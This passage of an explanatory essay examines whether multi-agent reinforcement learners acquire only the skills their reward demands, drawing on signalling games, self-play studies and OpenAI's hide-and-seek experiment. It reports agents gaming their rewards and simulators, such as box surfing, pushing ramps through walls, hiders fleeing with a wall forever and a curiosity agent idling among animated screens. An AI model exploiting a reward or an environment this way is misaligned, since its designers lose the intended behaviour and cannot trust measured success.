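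All three versions had the same reward, but their success rates on new objects ranged from a quarter to three quarters. So how far the skill extended beyond the rewarded situations depended on the limits the designers put on the agents.

Codes can also be tied to a particular partner. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, trained a simulated aerial observer to tell a ground vehicle which of four sectors held its goal. Pairs trained together succeeded 98 per cent of the time. The reward did not require a code that other partners could understand, and success fell to 14 per cent when the researchers combined an observer from one run with a vehicle from another.

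### Needlessly long messages

Agents can also be economical with information and wasteful with symbols. In a game by Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, the receiver had to identify which of 1,000 inputs the sender had seen. Some inputs came up far more often than others, as words do in a language. Messages could be up to 30 symbols long, and with an alphabet of 40 symbols the shortest possible code would have averaged 2.29. The agents' messages averaged 29.40, and the most common inputs had the longest ones. Human languages do the opposite and give common words short forms. (These figures, too, are for successful runs only.)

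This is consistent with Guess Number. With these frequencies, the inputs have an entropy of about 7.5 bits, and every successful code carried about that much because the receiver had to identify the exact input. A 30-symbol message can carry about 150 bits, so the agents used longer messages than necessary, but the game gave them no extra information to send.

Senders were not penalized for long messages, and the length seems to have helped the receiver. Untrained senders had no bias toward long messages, but untrained receivers responded more distinctly to trained senders' long messages than to shorter codes, which should make the long messages easier to tell apart. When Chaabouni and colleagues added a penalty for each symbol, the average message length fell to 7.22 and common inputs got the shortest messages, but fewer runs succeeded.

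Later experiments had similar results. Boldt and Mortensen's agents could also have sent shorter messages, but after training they always used the maximum length. In *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations*, Zhang, Verhoef and colleagues (2026) studied the human habit of keeping related words close together in a sentence. Their agents developed this habit consistently only when the listener had to interpret each sentence piece by piece as it arrived.

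Extra symbols can also become necessary when messages are noisy, though an observer who didn't know about the noise would take them for waste. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025) randomly blanked out symbols on the way to the receiver. The agents added redundancy, so that even part of a message was enough to pick out the right picture.

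### Agents that fall short of the minimum

Agents may also fail to learn a code that their reward demands. Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, trained a sender that saw examples of a rule for changing a coloured grid. It sent eight symbols to a receiver, which had to apply the rule to a new grid. When training mixed simple and complicated rules from the start, the sender eventually sent nearly the same message whatever it saw, and the pair solved only 2.3 per cent of new three-step rules.

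Once messages carry no information, the receiver learns to ignore them. Every message then earns the same reward, so training again does not, on average, push the sender towards any of them. This did no harm at k = 8, but here it left the agents stuck at a low reward. Starting training with one-step rules kept them from getting stuck and raised the success rate to 15.8 per cent. Adding a training term that favoured messages varying with the input did about as well. With another set of rules the agents never got stuck, and none of the four properties Capone tested predicted which sets carried that risk.

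Chauhan and Bera measured a similar failure with two robot arms that had to move an object together, only one of which could see the target. Two bits per message were enough, since a hand-written sender with four symbols typically solved the task every time. But training mostly didn't find a way to use them. A learned sender with the same four symbols typically scored 0.482, which the researchers could not distinguish statistically from the 0.368 that agents reached without messages.

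Average success rose from 0.562 to 0.857 when training started with a receiver that already understood the hand-written code. Part of that gain may come from the movement skills these agents also inherited and from their longer training. Still, the result suggests that the main obstacle was getting the sender and receiver to start communicating at the same time. In another task from the same study, two humanoid robots carried an object by fixed handles and succeeded almost every time without messages, because each could feel where the other was going.

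### How far signalling games carry

Of the four versions of the minimum-skill claim, these experiments best support the one about the least demanding strategy, provided that "least demanding" means easiest for two learners to find together. Counting bits or symbols instead gives the wrong prediction for the serial numbers and the 30-symbol messages. Agents may be unable to reach even an easy strategy if both have to change at once.

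Most of these agents were small networks that began with no language at all. Capone also tried the grid game with two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. Trained on reward, they fell into the same trap in every run, even when the easy rules came first. Adding the term that favoured varied messages produced informative codes in seven of eight cases, but the models using those codes solved only 6 to 8 per cent of new three-step rules. The trap is therefore not limited to tiny networks, though a pilot with a model of this size is weak evidence about much larger ones.

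Language models can also develop a code without any further training. In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini played a signalling game about eight objects. Their weights were fixed, so they adapted only through records of earlier rounds. Agents with a private notebook coordinated most reliably with 25 possible messages, and less reliably with just eight, one for each object. Chaabouni's small networks had also needed many more possible messages than there were inputs. Extra messages seem to help agents agree on a code, whether or not they use them. But no reward shaped the codes in Talebirad's experiment, so it can't test what reward training leaves out.

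A signalling game also leaves agents little to learn besides the code. Surplus bits in a message are much simpler than a surplus ability to climb or build, which an agent might later use for something else. Both agents are rewarded when the receiver succeeds, so the information it needs stays the same throughout training. Against an opponent that was also learning, the information an agent needed could change.

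## How other agents change what a reward demands

Suppose that skill in a game comes in levels and that the player at the higher level always wins. The reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. An agent that trains against a fixed level-3 opponent has to reach level 4 to win every game, and higher levels would add no reward. If it trains against copies of itself instead, the same reward always demands one level more than the agent has, until the game has no higher levels. At level 4, for example, the agent only draws with its copies and would need level 5 to beat them.

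*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) compares Go with an imagined solitaire version. In the solitaire version, the player places black stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent who places a white stone after each black one turns the game into Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

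In most games the stronger player wins more often, but not always. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe such games with the formula behind chess ratings:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose an agent's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its lead over its opponent in skill levels. (The general formula multiplies d by a constant, which is 1 here.) When the players are equal, the agent wins half its games, and its chance of winning rises with skill at a rate of 0.25 per level. With a lead of three levels, it wins 95 per cent of games and the rate falls to 0.045. With a lead of five, the rate is below 0.007. In this kind of game, more skill always helps against a fixed opponent, but the benefit soon becomes too small to distinguish from noise. Self-play keeps the benefit near its maximum because the agent faces opponents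 of about equal skill.

Training against a fixed opponent can even be a poor way to learn to beat that opponent. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained agents on a card game in which four players race to empty their hands. One agent trained only against a rule-based program, and another only against current copies of itself. In tests against three copies of the program, the self-play agent won 43.5 per cent of games and the other agent won 37.8 per cent, where an evenly matched player would win 25 per cent. Neither agent won half its games, so both still had room to improve against the program. Patwa suspects that playing against the program kept leading to the same few situations, so the agent explored less. But Patwa ran each kind of training only once, so luck may account for part of the gap.

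Skills that agents develop against one opponent can also be very narrow. In Core War, a programming game from 1984, programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, had a language model rewrite such programs over and over and kept the versions that fought best. They first evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, the evolved programs could beat or tie 96.3 per cent of the human-written ones, but a single program managed only 27.9 per cent on average. In a second experiment, each new program had to beat its predecessors, and later programs did better against human-written opponents they had never met. (The same problem can arise when developers train a language model against a fixed opponent.)

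### How competition stalls

Agents can keep improving indefinitely only if beating the latest opponent requires getting better at the game. The table compares the level game with the rock-paper-scissors cycle from the first section. In both, each version of the agent has learned to beat the previous one.

| Version | Level game | Results against earlier versions | Rock-paper-scissors | Results against earlier versions |
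|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | – | Rock | – |
| 2 | Level 2 | Beats 1 | Paper | Beats 1 |
| 3 | Level 3 | Beats 1 and 2 | Scissors | Beats 2, loses to 1 |
| 4 | Level 4 | Beats 1, 2 and 3 | Rock | Beats 3, loses to 2, draws with 1 |

In rock-paper-scissors, version 4 is the same as version 1. Leibo and colleagues call this an autocurriculum that "endlessly chases its own tail". A designer who compared each version only with the one before would still see steady progress in both games.

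Most games are partly transitive and partly cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part, in which each agent has a rating and the higher-rated agent wins, and a cyclic part, in which each agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses to others. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) instead sorts strategies into ranked clusters. A large cluster means a lot of cycling at that rank, so a game can be highly cyclic at one level of skill and almost transitive at another.

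In a mixed game, an agent can go in circles even when real progress is available. Suppose rock-paper-scissors players also have skill levels, and a player's score is its lead in levels, plus 2 if its hand wins or minus 2 if it loses. Against a copy of itself, an agent gains 1 by rising a level and 2 by switching to the hand that beats its current one. If it can change only one thing at a time and always takes the larger gain, it will switch hands forever and never rise a level.

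Keeping old opponents in training can fix this. If the agent meets rock, paper and scissors equally often, every hand earns zero on average, but a higher level still gains 1. In Core War, Kumar and colleagues counted trios of programs in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. They found 77 per cent fewer of these trios when each new program faced up to ten of its predecessors instead of only the latest.

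Opponents can also be too old to be useful for training. Bansal and colleagues trained simulated wrestlers against different selections of past opponents, then matched the resulting agents against each other. Humanoid wrestlers won 25 per cent of these matches if they had trained only against the latest opponent, 63 per cent if they had faced opponents from the more recent half of training, and 35 per cent if they had faced opponents from the whole of it. For four-legged wrestlers, the whole history worked best. The researchers suggest that an early humanoid can't stand up and loses within a few steps, so matches against it are mostly wasted, while an early four-legged wrestler is still a decent opponent in a small ring. In Patwa's card game, current copies worked slightly better than old ones, but chance could easily produce the gap of three percentage points in 1,000 test games.

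Competing agents also learn very little once one side is so far ahead that it nearly always wins. This may be why one of Bansal's four-legged racers never recovered after its opponent pulled ahead. Training can also get stuck in a local optimum, a strategy that no small change improves. Zhang and colleagues' survey of self-play lists this as another risk of always playing against the latest version.

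Finally, a game can run out of useful strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays each move with probability one third has an expected return of zero against any opponent. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Leibo and colleagues expect competition in games with few strategies to approach such an equilibrium. Chess and Go have so many strategies that self-play programs kept finding new ones. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, rediscovered several standard sequences from human play and later abandoned some of them for new variations. So an agent that stops using a strategy isn't necessarily cycling through the same few strategies.

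### The problem problem

Leibo and colleagues describe what they call the "problem problem". An agent on its own can become only as clever as its environment makes useful, so researchers who want cleverer agents have to keep designing new environments by hand. Ngo raised much the same concern a year later in an essay on environments as a bottleneck.

Agents rarely try complex behaviour by chance, so they can't learn it. Leibo's team proposes a solution called exploration by exploitation. If the environment changes so that an agent's old behaviour earns less reward, the agent ends up in new situations and tries new actions just by following its reward. Other learners keep changing the environment in this way. When one player learns to counter its rival's strategy, the rival has to find a new one, which the first player then has to counter. The hide-and-seek agents went through six stages of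 strategy and counter-strategy like this.

Such a change can also create opportunities. For example, animals that reach an uninhabited island may be able to forage in ways that competition prevented on the mainland.

Cooperation creates new problems too. If everybody may use a pasture, each herder gains by adding animals until the grass is gone. A rule against overgrazing solves this, but somebody has to enforce it, and everyone would rather leave that to others. The group then needs a rule about enforcement, which has the same problem.

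This idea is modelled on evolution, in which living things faced a series of problems that nobody designed. Early photosynthesising organisms produced most of the oxygen in the air, and many later organisms evolved to depend on it. According to one theory that Leibo's team discusses, humans became intelligent because they had to outwit increasingly clever rivals within their own groups.

These examples support the claim that organisms set problems for one another, but they are weaker evidence that the problems keep getting harder. Leibo and colleagues ask whether autocurricula will be diverse enough and answer "Perhaps not", because the problems may repeat in cycles. They also point out that the same mechanisms act on other animals, which have not accumulated inventions as humans have. They think humans escaped the cycles because human culture preserves old solutions for a very long time.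 A stock of past opponents serves a similar purpose in self-play.

This argument is consistent with the minimum-skill claim. If an agent's rivals keep improving, it needs more and more skills to keep winning, so an agent that learns only what it needs could still end up with many skills.

### Simple games and complex players

Bansal and colleagues claimed that competing agents can learn behaviour far more complex than their environment. They trained humanoid and four-legged bodies on four games, though not every body played every game:

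- In Run to Goal, two agents start face to face, and each tries to reach the far side first.
- In You Shall Not Pass, one agent tries to get across and the other tries to stop it.
- In Sumo, each agent tries to knock the other over or push it out of a round ring.
- In Kick and Defend, one agent takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal.

The reward was generally 1,000 for a win and −1,000 for a loss. Once the starting reward for walking and standing had faded out, agents got almost no reward for particular movements. The goalkeeper was an exception, with 500 extra for touching the ball and another 500 for still being on its feet after a successful defence. Blockers learned to raise their arms, and their opponents learned to duck under them. One wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers learned to move quickly left and right near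 the ball to fool the goalkeeper.

Whether these agents were more complex than their environment depends on what counts as the environment. The arenas and rules were simple, but each agent's environment also includes its opponent, and Bansal's team says the environment effectively becomes more complex as the opponents improve. The team also had no measure of complexity and relied on descriptions and videos of the agents' behavior.

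In one comparison, some agents kept receiving the starting reward for basic movements throughout training instead of having it fade out. The wrestlers then merely stood and moved towards the centre of the ring, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. Both usually lost to agents whose starting reward had faded out, so keeping that reward hindered better strategies. But all these agents trained against opponents, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of competition.

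Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, tested this more directly by training racing drones with and without a rival. Both setups used the same reward, which gave 10 for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first, with small penalties for crashes and sharp turns. On a difficult track with four obstacles, the drone that trained alone failed to complete three laps in any of 50 attempts. Drones that trained against a rival learned to overtake and block, and they won 91 per cent of their simulated races on average, including races on tracks with obstacles.

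A rival clearly makes overtaking and blocking more useful. The lone drone's failure to finish is harder to explain this way, because passing gates earned points with or without a rival. The researchers think competition led the drones to try a wider range of behaviour, which resembles exploration by exploitation.

The trained drone also flew less aggressively after its rival had crashed, when it could collect the remaining rewards without taking risks. It averaged 5.3 metres per second, compared with 5.9 against an active rival, and passed through the final gate at 5.4 metres per second, compared with 8.3.

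### When other agents do the work

Other agents can also make a skill unnecessary. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, put four agents in a world that resembles the video game Minecraft. Each agent earns a point the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, such as collecting coal or making a pickaxe, and a small reward for improving its health. To make a pickaxe, an agent needs a crafting table nearby. Building a table takes wood, but any agent can use it once it is built.

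When agents used a table, they had built it themselves less than 10 per cent of the time, although choosing at random among the four agents' tables would give 25 per cent. An agent could earn a point for placing its first table but nothing for a second, so finding a table was often better than building one. An agent on its own has to build a table before it can make a pickaxe, but an agent in a group can use a table that another agent has built.

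Agents trained in groups had overall scores similar to those of an agent trained alone, but they more often reached difficult achievements such as placing a furnace. Ye and colleagues attribute this to shared tools rather than to agents learning by watching each other. To test whether watching helped, they trained new agents alongside experts that only some of the new agents could see. The invisible experts still built tables, so any difference had to come from watching. Agents that could see an expert averaged 14.4 achievements and the others 15.4, a difference well within the spread of the results.

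This is good evidence that the agents' success did not depend on social learning, but the test was not very sensitive. The experts averaged only 15.8 achievements, so an agent that reached 15.4 without watching them had little to gain from copying them. Letting agents use only their own tables would test the tool-sharing explanation directly.

When Ye's team increased competition in this world by giving agents a reward of 1 for attacking another agent and penalizing the victim 0.5, the agents stayed further apart and reached fewer achievements. Attacking required no tools, so the change rewarded fighting without making crafting any more necessary. Sharing all rewards within the group also reduced achievements, probably because shared rewards are noisier.

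### Evolution without a reward

Agents can also develop skills when nobody has written a reward. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents, each with its own small neural network. The agents need water, energy and a material called biomass. An agent that gathers enough can reproduce, and its offspring inherits its weights with small random changes. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, says "the only way an agent changes is through mutation" (John, 2026, *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, Kempner Institute, Harvard).

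In one world, the agents lived in the sea beside a beach. Some wandered onto land, couldn't find their way back and died, and their biomass stayed where they fell. In a typical run, this drained the sea of biomass until the population died out after about 185,000 steps. But the dead agents also left plenty of food for any agent that could walk inland and return.

When Bejjani and colleagues gave the agents a compass, some evolved to make these trips, which the researchers call mining. They say mining has appeared when the biomass on land falls at least 10 per cent below its peak.

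| World size (squares) | Runs with mining, compass | Runs with mining, no compass |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Each setting had only four runs, but a larger analysis of 192 runs found the same pattern. The rate at which mining appeared was about 35 times as high in populations with a compass as in those without one, and about six times as high in 512 × 512 worlds as in 128 × 128 worlds.

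The food inland would have been just as valuable to agents without a compass, but their networks had no memory, so they had little information about which way the water was. A skill can be very useful and still not appear because agents lack the information it depends on.

The effect of world size is harder to interpret. Small populations often died out before evolving anything useful. The number of agents at the start made no difference, because each population soon adjusted to the available food. Bejjani's team argues that a large world is more than a collection of small ones. They compared 4 worlds of 512 × 512 squares with 64 worlds of 128 × 128, keeping the total area and total starting population the same. Mining appeared in all the large worlds but only unreliably in the small ones.

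This comparison doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that a large world just offers more opportunities to discover mining, without making it any more useful. A useful mutation has to arise only once to be able to spread. If a small world has an even chance of producing miners, and the chances are independent, 16 such worlds joined together would all fail only about once in 65,000 times.

Although these agents have no written reward, they are still under pressure to learn some skills over others, because agents that gather more resources leave more offspring. In another world, where agents could kill each other and take what their victims carried, the researchers halved the damage of an attack. The populations then evolved to attack less often and less effectively, and to spend more time looking for food.

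## The hide-and-seek experiment and its tool use

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, the hiders receive a reward of 1 at each step if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers receive the opposite. Baker and colleagues gave no reward for handling objects, yet the agents built forts, climbed into them with ramps and rode around on boxes. Whether they learned more than the reward demanded depends on why each skill appeared when it did, and on why some skills failed to appear in other versions of the game.

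### The rules

Each team has one to three agents, which play in a square arena in a physics simulator. The arena contains boxes and ramps, along with randomly generated rooms and walls that agents can't move. An agent can push itself in any direction, turn, grab an object, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees what is in front of it unless something blocks the view, and it can sense how far away the nearest obstacles are.

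A game lasts 240 steps, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. The seekers can't move for the first 96, and neither team gains or loses points during this preparation phase, which leaves 144 scored steps. Ignoring discounting, hiders score 144 if they stay out of sight throughout those steps, −144 if a seeker always sees them, and 108 − 36 = 72 if they are in view for a quarter of the time. Building a fort during the preparation phase helps the hiders' score only later, when the seekers see them less, so training has to connect the building with points that arrive many steps afterwards.

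The agents learn by self-play. Each agent's policy uses only that agent's observations. The critic, which estimates the average return during training, also receives the positions of objects and agents that are out of view.

### Six stages

The table gives approximate counts. The last one comes from Quanta Magazine and the others from Baker and colleagues.

| Stage | Games so far | New strategy | What the other team had just learned |
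|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | – |
| 2 | 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls and lock the boxes in place | To chase hiders down |
| 3 | 100 million | Seekers push a ramp up to the fort and climb in | To build forts |
| 4 | 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | To use ramps |
| 5 | 380 million | Seekers ride a box to the fort ("box surfing") | To lock the ramps away |
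| 6 | 458 million | Hiders lock the boxes before they build | To surf on boxes |

Most of these strategies would have earned little reward one stage earlier. Seekers have little use for a ramp until hiders build a fort they can climb into, and hiders gain nothing by locking ramps away until seekers use them.

Box surfing relies on a quirk of the simulator. The boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, and by stage 4 the hiders have locked the ramps at the edge of the arena. The seekers can still climb a locked ramp, so they bring a box to it, walk up and step onto the box. Agents move by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator allows this even when they aren't on the ground. If a seeker standing on a box grabs it and moves, the box moves too. The seeker can then ride the box to the fort and look over the wall.

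Ramp defence appeared about 10 million games after ramp use, but box surfing took another 270 million, more than twice as many as all the earlier stages together. This is probably because some strategies are much easier to find by accident. A hider gains a little by dragging a ramp almost anywhere inconvenient for the seekers, which training can reinforce. A seeker gains nothing from putting a box beside a ramp unless it also climbs up, steps across, grabs the box and rides it to the hiders. If each of these five moves had a one-in-ten chance, the whole sequence would occur about once in 100,000 attempts.

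In *AutoDIME*, Kanitscheider and Edwards (2022) trained agents on a simpler version of the game and tracked the hiders' reward through the first four stages. It fell when the seekers learned to chase, rose when the hiders barricaded themselves, fell when the seekers used a ramp to climb in, and rose again when the hiders kept the ramp from them. This pattern would be expected if each strategy raised the return of the team that learned it.

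The agreement is limited evidence because researchers identify the stages by watching games and measuring how far objects move, which makes a strategy that changes who wins much easier to notice than a harmless habit. If hiders also nudged a few boxes that they never used, researchers would not count this as a seventh stage. Switching off one behaviour at a time in agents from the last stage would be a better test.

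### What the designers expected

The first four stages did not surprise the researchers. Once the hiders locked the ramps away, the seekers seemed to have no tool left, and Baker and colleagues believed ramp defence would be the final stage. If they had stopped training at 200 million games, they would have reported four stages and might have concluded that the game required no further skills. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that box surfing "definitely surprised" the team. OpenAI wrote in its post about the experiment that the agents found some strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

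Box surfing raised the seekers' reward because it let them reach hiders they could no longer reach in any other way they had found. Yet if the team had listed beforehand every skill the game demanded, the list would have ended with ramp defence, and box surfing would have looked surplus. The designers had written the reward and built the arena, and they still misjudged which skills would raise that reward in that arena. Anyone who uses the minimum-skill claim to predict what agents will learn has the same problem, and often knows the environment less well.

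Box surfing was one of several ways the agents exploited the simulator. Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's post, mentions seekers that ran at a wall with a ramp at a suitable angle and launched themselves upwards. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how hiders got rid of a ramp altogether by pushing it into a corner of the play area at just the right angle until it passed through the wall. The designers had wanted strategies like those a human player might try, but the reward depended only on whether a seeker could see a hider, so removing a ramp served the hiders as well as locking it.

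Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI firm Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw no groundbreaking methods in the hide-and-seek work. He also doubted that the result should surprise anyone, since AI players had already invented new strategies in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft.

### Easier ways to win

The claim that agents settle on the cheapest sufficient strategy gets its best support from an early build of the game. The arena had no boundary at first, according to Dharna and colleagues. The hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall and then ran backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. They always won. The researchers put walls around the play area and added a penalty for going too far outside it, and after that the hiders started to build. (Packt Hub tells it slightly differently. In its version, the hiders run off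 with a box, and only in rare cases.)

This comes close to a proper test of the claim, which would block one winning strategy and see which one the agents find next. The reward for staying hidden stayed the same, and the agents started building forts once running away no longer worked. But the story is an anecdote from development, and the early builds may have differed in other ways. If it is accurate, the boundary and the penalty for crossing it contributed a lot to the tool use, although neither involves tools.

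Baker and colleagues also tried two variants with food. In one, the hiders could earn extra reward from food within a limited region of the arena. They built large forts when the region's side was a fifth as long as the arena's, but ignored the food when the side was a quarter as long.

If the region is square, the change increased its share of the arena from 4 per cent to 6.25 per cent. Enclosing more ground presumably takes more boxes and more time, and the hiders also have to stay out of sight. The food may therefore no longer have been worth the effort, or the hiders may never have managed to build a fort of that size and so never learned how much reward it would bring. Agents that already know how to build the larger fort should give it up if the first explanation is right and keep building it if the second is. The reward included food in both versions, which evidently wasn't enough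 to make the agents go after it.

In the other variant, the hiders had to protect food, and the designers hoped they would build a large fort. The hiders never built one and instead trapped the seekers, which also protected the food. The trap was probably easier to build than a fort, at least if the seekers had to stand still at the start, as they do in the main game.

The agents thus had three chances to use a large or elaborate construction where something simpler would do, and each time they did the simpler thing. It is hard to say how much simpler, because without a separate measure of difficulty we can only rank the options by common sense, and the designers' common sense had already been wrong once.

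### Agents rewarded for novelty

To test whether any agent that plays with boxes for long enough will build forts, Baker and colleagues trained other agents on a reward for novelty, which researchers often call curiosity or intrinsic motivation. Each agent counted its visits to each situation and earned more for reaching those it had visited less often. One version defined a situation only by the positions of the boxes, so an agent could earn reward only by getting boxes to new places. Another version included everything that the hide-and-seek agents could observe.

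The curious agents moved objects around with no apparent aim, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. When more features of the situation counted towards novelty, the curious agents' use of the objects seemed even less meaningful. OpenAI concluded that, as environments grow, competition will be better than curiosity at producing skills that interest humans.

The result counts against the idea that a rich environment is enough by itself. The curious agents had the same kinds of objects and, in one version, a much more direct incentive to move boxes. But a shelter earned them no more reward than any other unfamiliar arrangement, and they learned to do what was rewarded. However, the researchers made this comparison largely by eye, and by "meaningful" they meant roughly what a person would recognise as purposeful. The curious agents might well do better on a different measure, such as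 how many distinct arrangements they produced.

Agents rewarded for curiosity can also find shortcuts. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in the video game Pokémon Red that earned reward for seeing new screens. Its designer, Whidden, wanted it to explore the map, but it stayed in the starting town, where the animated water and flowers and the passing characters kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent left the town.

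### Useful skills that failed to appear

All six stages appeared in the main experiment, where the layout and the size of the teams varied from game to game. Baker and colleagues reduced this variety in several steps, and only two stages appeared in the least varied version. A single familiar layout may demand fewer skills, since one routine is enough to win. Alternatively, the later skills may be just as useful there but harder to discover by chance, because no game begins with a ramp next to a fort.

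Batch size also affected whether the agents reached ramp defence. With batches of 32,000 samples or more, they needed roughly the same number of games to reach it. With 8,000 or 16,000, they did not reach it in the allotted games, though they might have with more. The rules and reward were the same in every case. Chance errors in an update shrink with the square root of the batch size, so an update from 8,000 samples is about twice as noisy as one from 32,000.

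Baker's team also restricted the critic to what the agents themselves could see, and those agents stopped at stage 3. The critic takes no part in the game, but without the ramps' positions it estimates the average return badly. So the hiders failed to learn ramp defence, even though it would have earned them as much reward as it did with the unrestricted critic.

Kanitscheider and Edwards give the clearest numbers. Their version of the game has two hiders, two seekers, two boxes, one ramp, and a single room in a corner of the arena. They widened the arena from the original 6 metres to 9 and doubled the length of a game to 160 steps. They expected a larger arena to make skills harder to discover, because an agent is less likely to move the right object to the right place by chance. In each setting, they trained at least eight sets of agents, each from a different random start.

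In some settings, a second learning system, the "teacher", chose where the boxes and the ramp started. It received the positions of the agents and doors and earned reward for setting up games that the agents still seemed able to learn from. The researchers tried three ways of measuring whether the agents had more to learn. They tested all the agents with random starting positions.

| How the starting positions were chosen in training | Runs that reached ramp use | Runs that reached ramp defence |
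|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | 25% |
| By a teacher that looks for errors in the critic's predictions | 100% | 100% |
| By a teacher that looks for disagreement between two critics | 100% | 89% |
| By a teacher that looks for disagreement between the policy and a network trained to copy it | 60% | 36% |

The teacher changed where the ramp started but did not reward the agents for touching it. With a good teacher, nearly every run went through all four stages. This favours the second interpretation of the reduced-variety experiment, that the agents missed skills because they rarely came across them.

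In 40 per cent of the runs with random positions, the seekers never learned to use the ramp, though climbing the barricades would have helped them. They kept to plain chasing because they hadn't found anything better. This doesn't support the claim that training stops at the first adequate skill, because the barricades had already cut the seekers' reward and chasing was no longer adequate.

The successful runs don't clearly refute the claim either. Hiders switched from running to building forts only after the seekers had learned to catch them, whereas the claim is about skills that still earn a good return. Such skills rarely last in self-play because opponents learn to counter them. Hide-and-seek is therefore poor evidence for or against this version of the minimum-skill claim, although it shows very well how long a useful skill can go undiscovered.

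*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) explains the same difficulty with a small example. Two players play up to n rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The first player gets a reward of 1 for winning every round, but if that player fails to win a round, the game ends and neither player gets anything. With random play, the first player succeeds in one game out of 3ⁿ, which for ten rounds is one in 59,049. If training begins at the last round, the first player wins the reward in one game out of three. Once the agents have learned what the last round is worth, they can practise the last two, and so on back to the start. The number of games they need then grows in proportion to n.

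In a larger game nobody knows which positions to practise first. Chen and colleagues store positions from earlier games and restart from some of them, choosing each position s with a probability proportional to

w(s) = α · (E[V_new(s) − V_old(s)])² + Var[V(s)]

V(s) is the estimated value of position s to one side. Each player has a critic that estimates it, and E and Var are the average and variance over the two critics. The first term is large when the estimates have changed a lot between two successive versions of the critics, and the second is large when the critics disagree. α sets the balance between the terms. A large value of either term suggests that the agents can still learn from that position. Early in hide-and-seek, the method favours positions in which a hider already stands near a box. The agents went through the same four stages as in ordinary self-play and needed about half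 as many samples.

### Repetitions and extensions

Baker and colleagues think agents in this game will probably never get past the sixth stage. They had thought the same about stage 4, so the prediction deserves some caution. Later work has given no reason to doubt it, but most of that work stops at an earlier stage.

The closest replication is by Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), who built a system called *SRL* for running reinforcement learning on very large numbers of processors. They used the same arena, network and training settings as the original and reproduced the first four stages up to five times faster. When they doubled the size of the arena without lengthening the games, the agents still learned to lock the ramps, in one case using more than 15,000 processor cores. Mei and colleagues report no box surfing, but this may only mean that training ended sooner. They measured speed by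 the time to reach ramp defence, and the original agents needed more than three times as many games to learn box surfing as to learn ramp defence.

Ingmar Kanitscheider and Yi Wu, who worked on these confirmations, were also on the original team. Wu is an author of both Mei's and Chen's papers. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) were not on that team, but their *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* changed the experiment a great deal. Their agents fly, so there are no ramps. The hiders went through four levels of increasing difficulty and earned a reward for closing off a door or window, which is more or less a reward for building a fort. They learned to run away and then to barricade themselves. Without the levels, after 3.3 million steps they had learned only to run away.

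Kamal and colleagues present their result as much faster than OpenAI's because their hiders built shelters after 2.3 million steps instead of 25 million. But OpenAI's figure counts whole games, and 25 million games of 240 steps each are 6 billion steps. A comparison of speed means little anyway, because Kamal and colleagues rewarded the hiders for building shelters and OpenAI did not.

*AgentGarten* (2026), the newest version of the experiment, starts with agents that already know what a ramp is. One hider and one seeker, both controlled by a pretrained AI model, take turns in a similar arena. They see it only through generated first-person images and act by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each side reviews what went wrong and adds notes to a "playbook", which it reads before the next round. The hiders were building a shelter from panels by round 4 (at most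 20 games), and the seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10 (at most 50 games). One seeker leapt from the ramp and fell short, then moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

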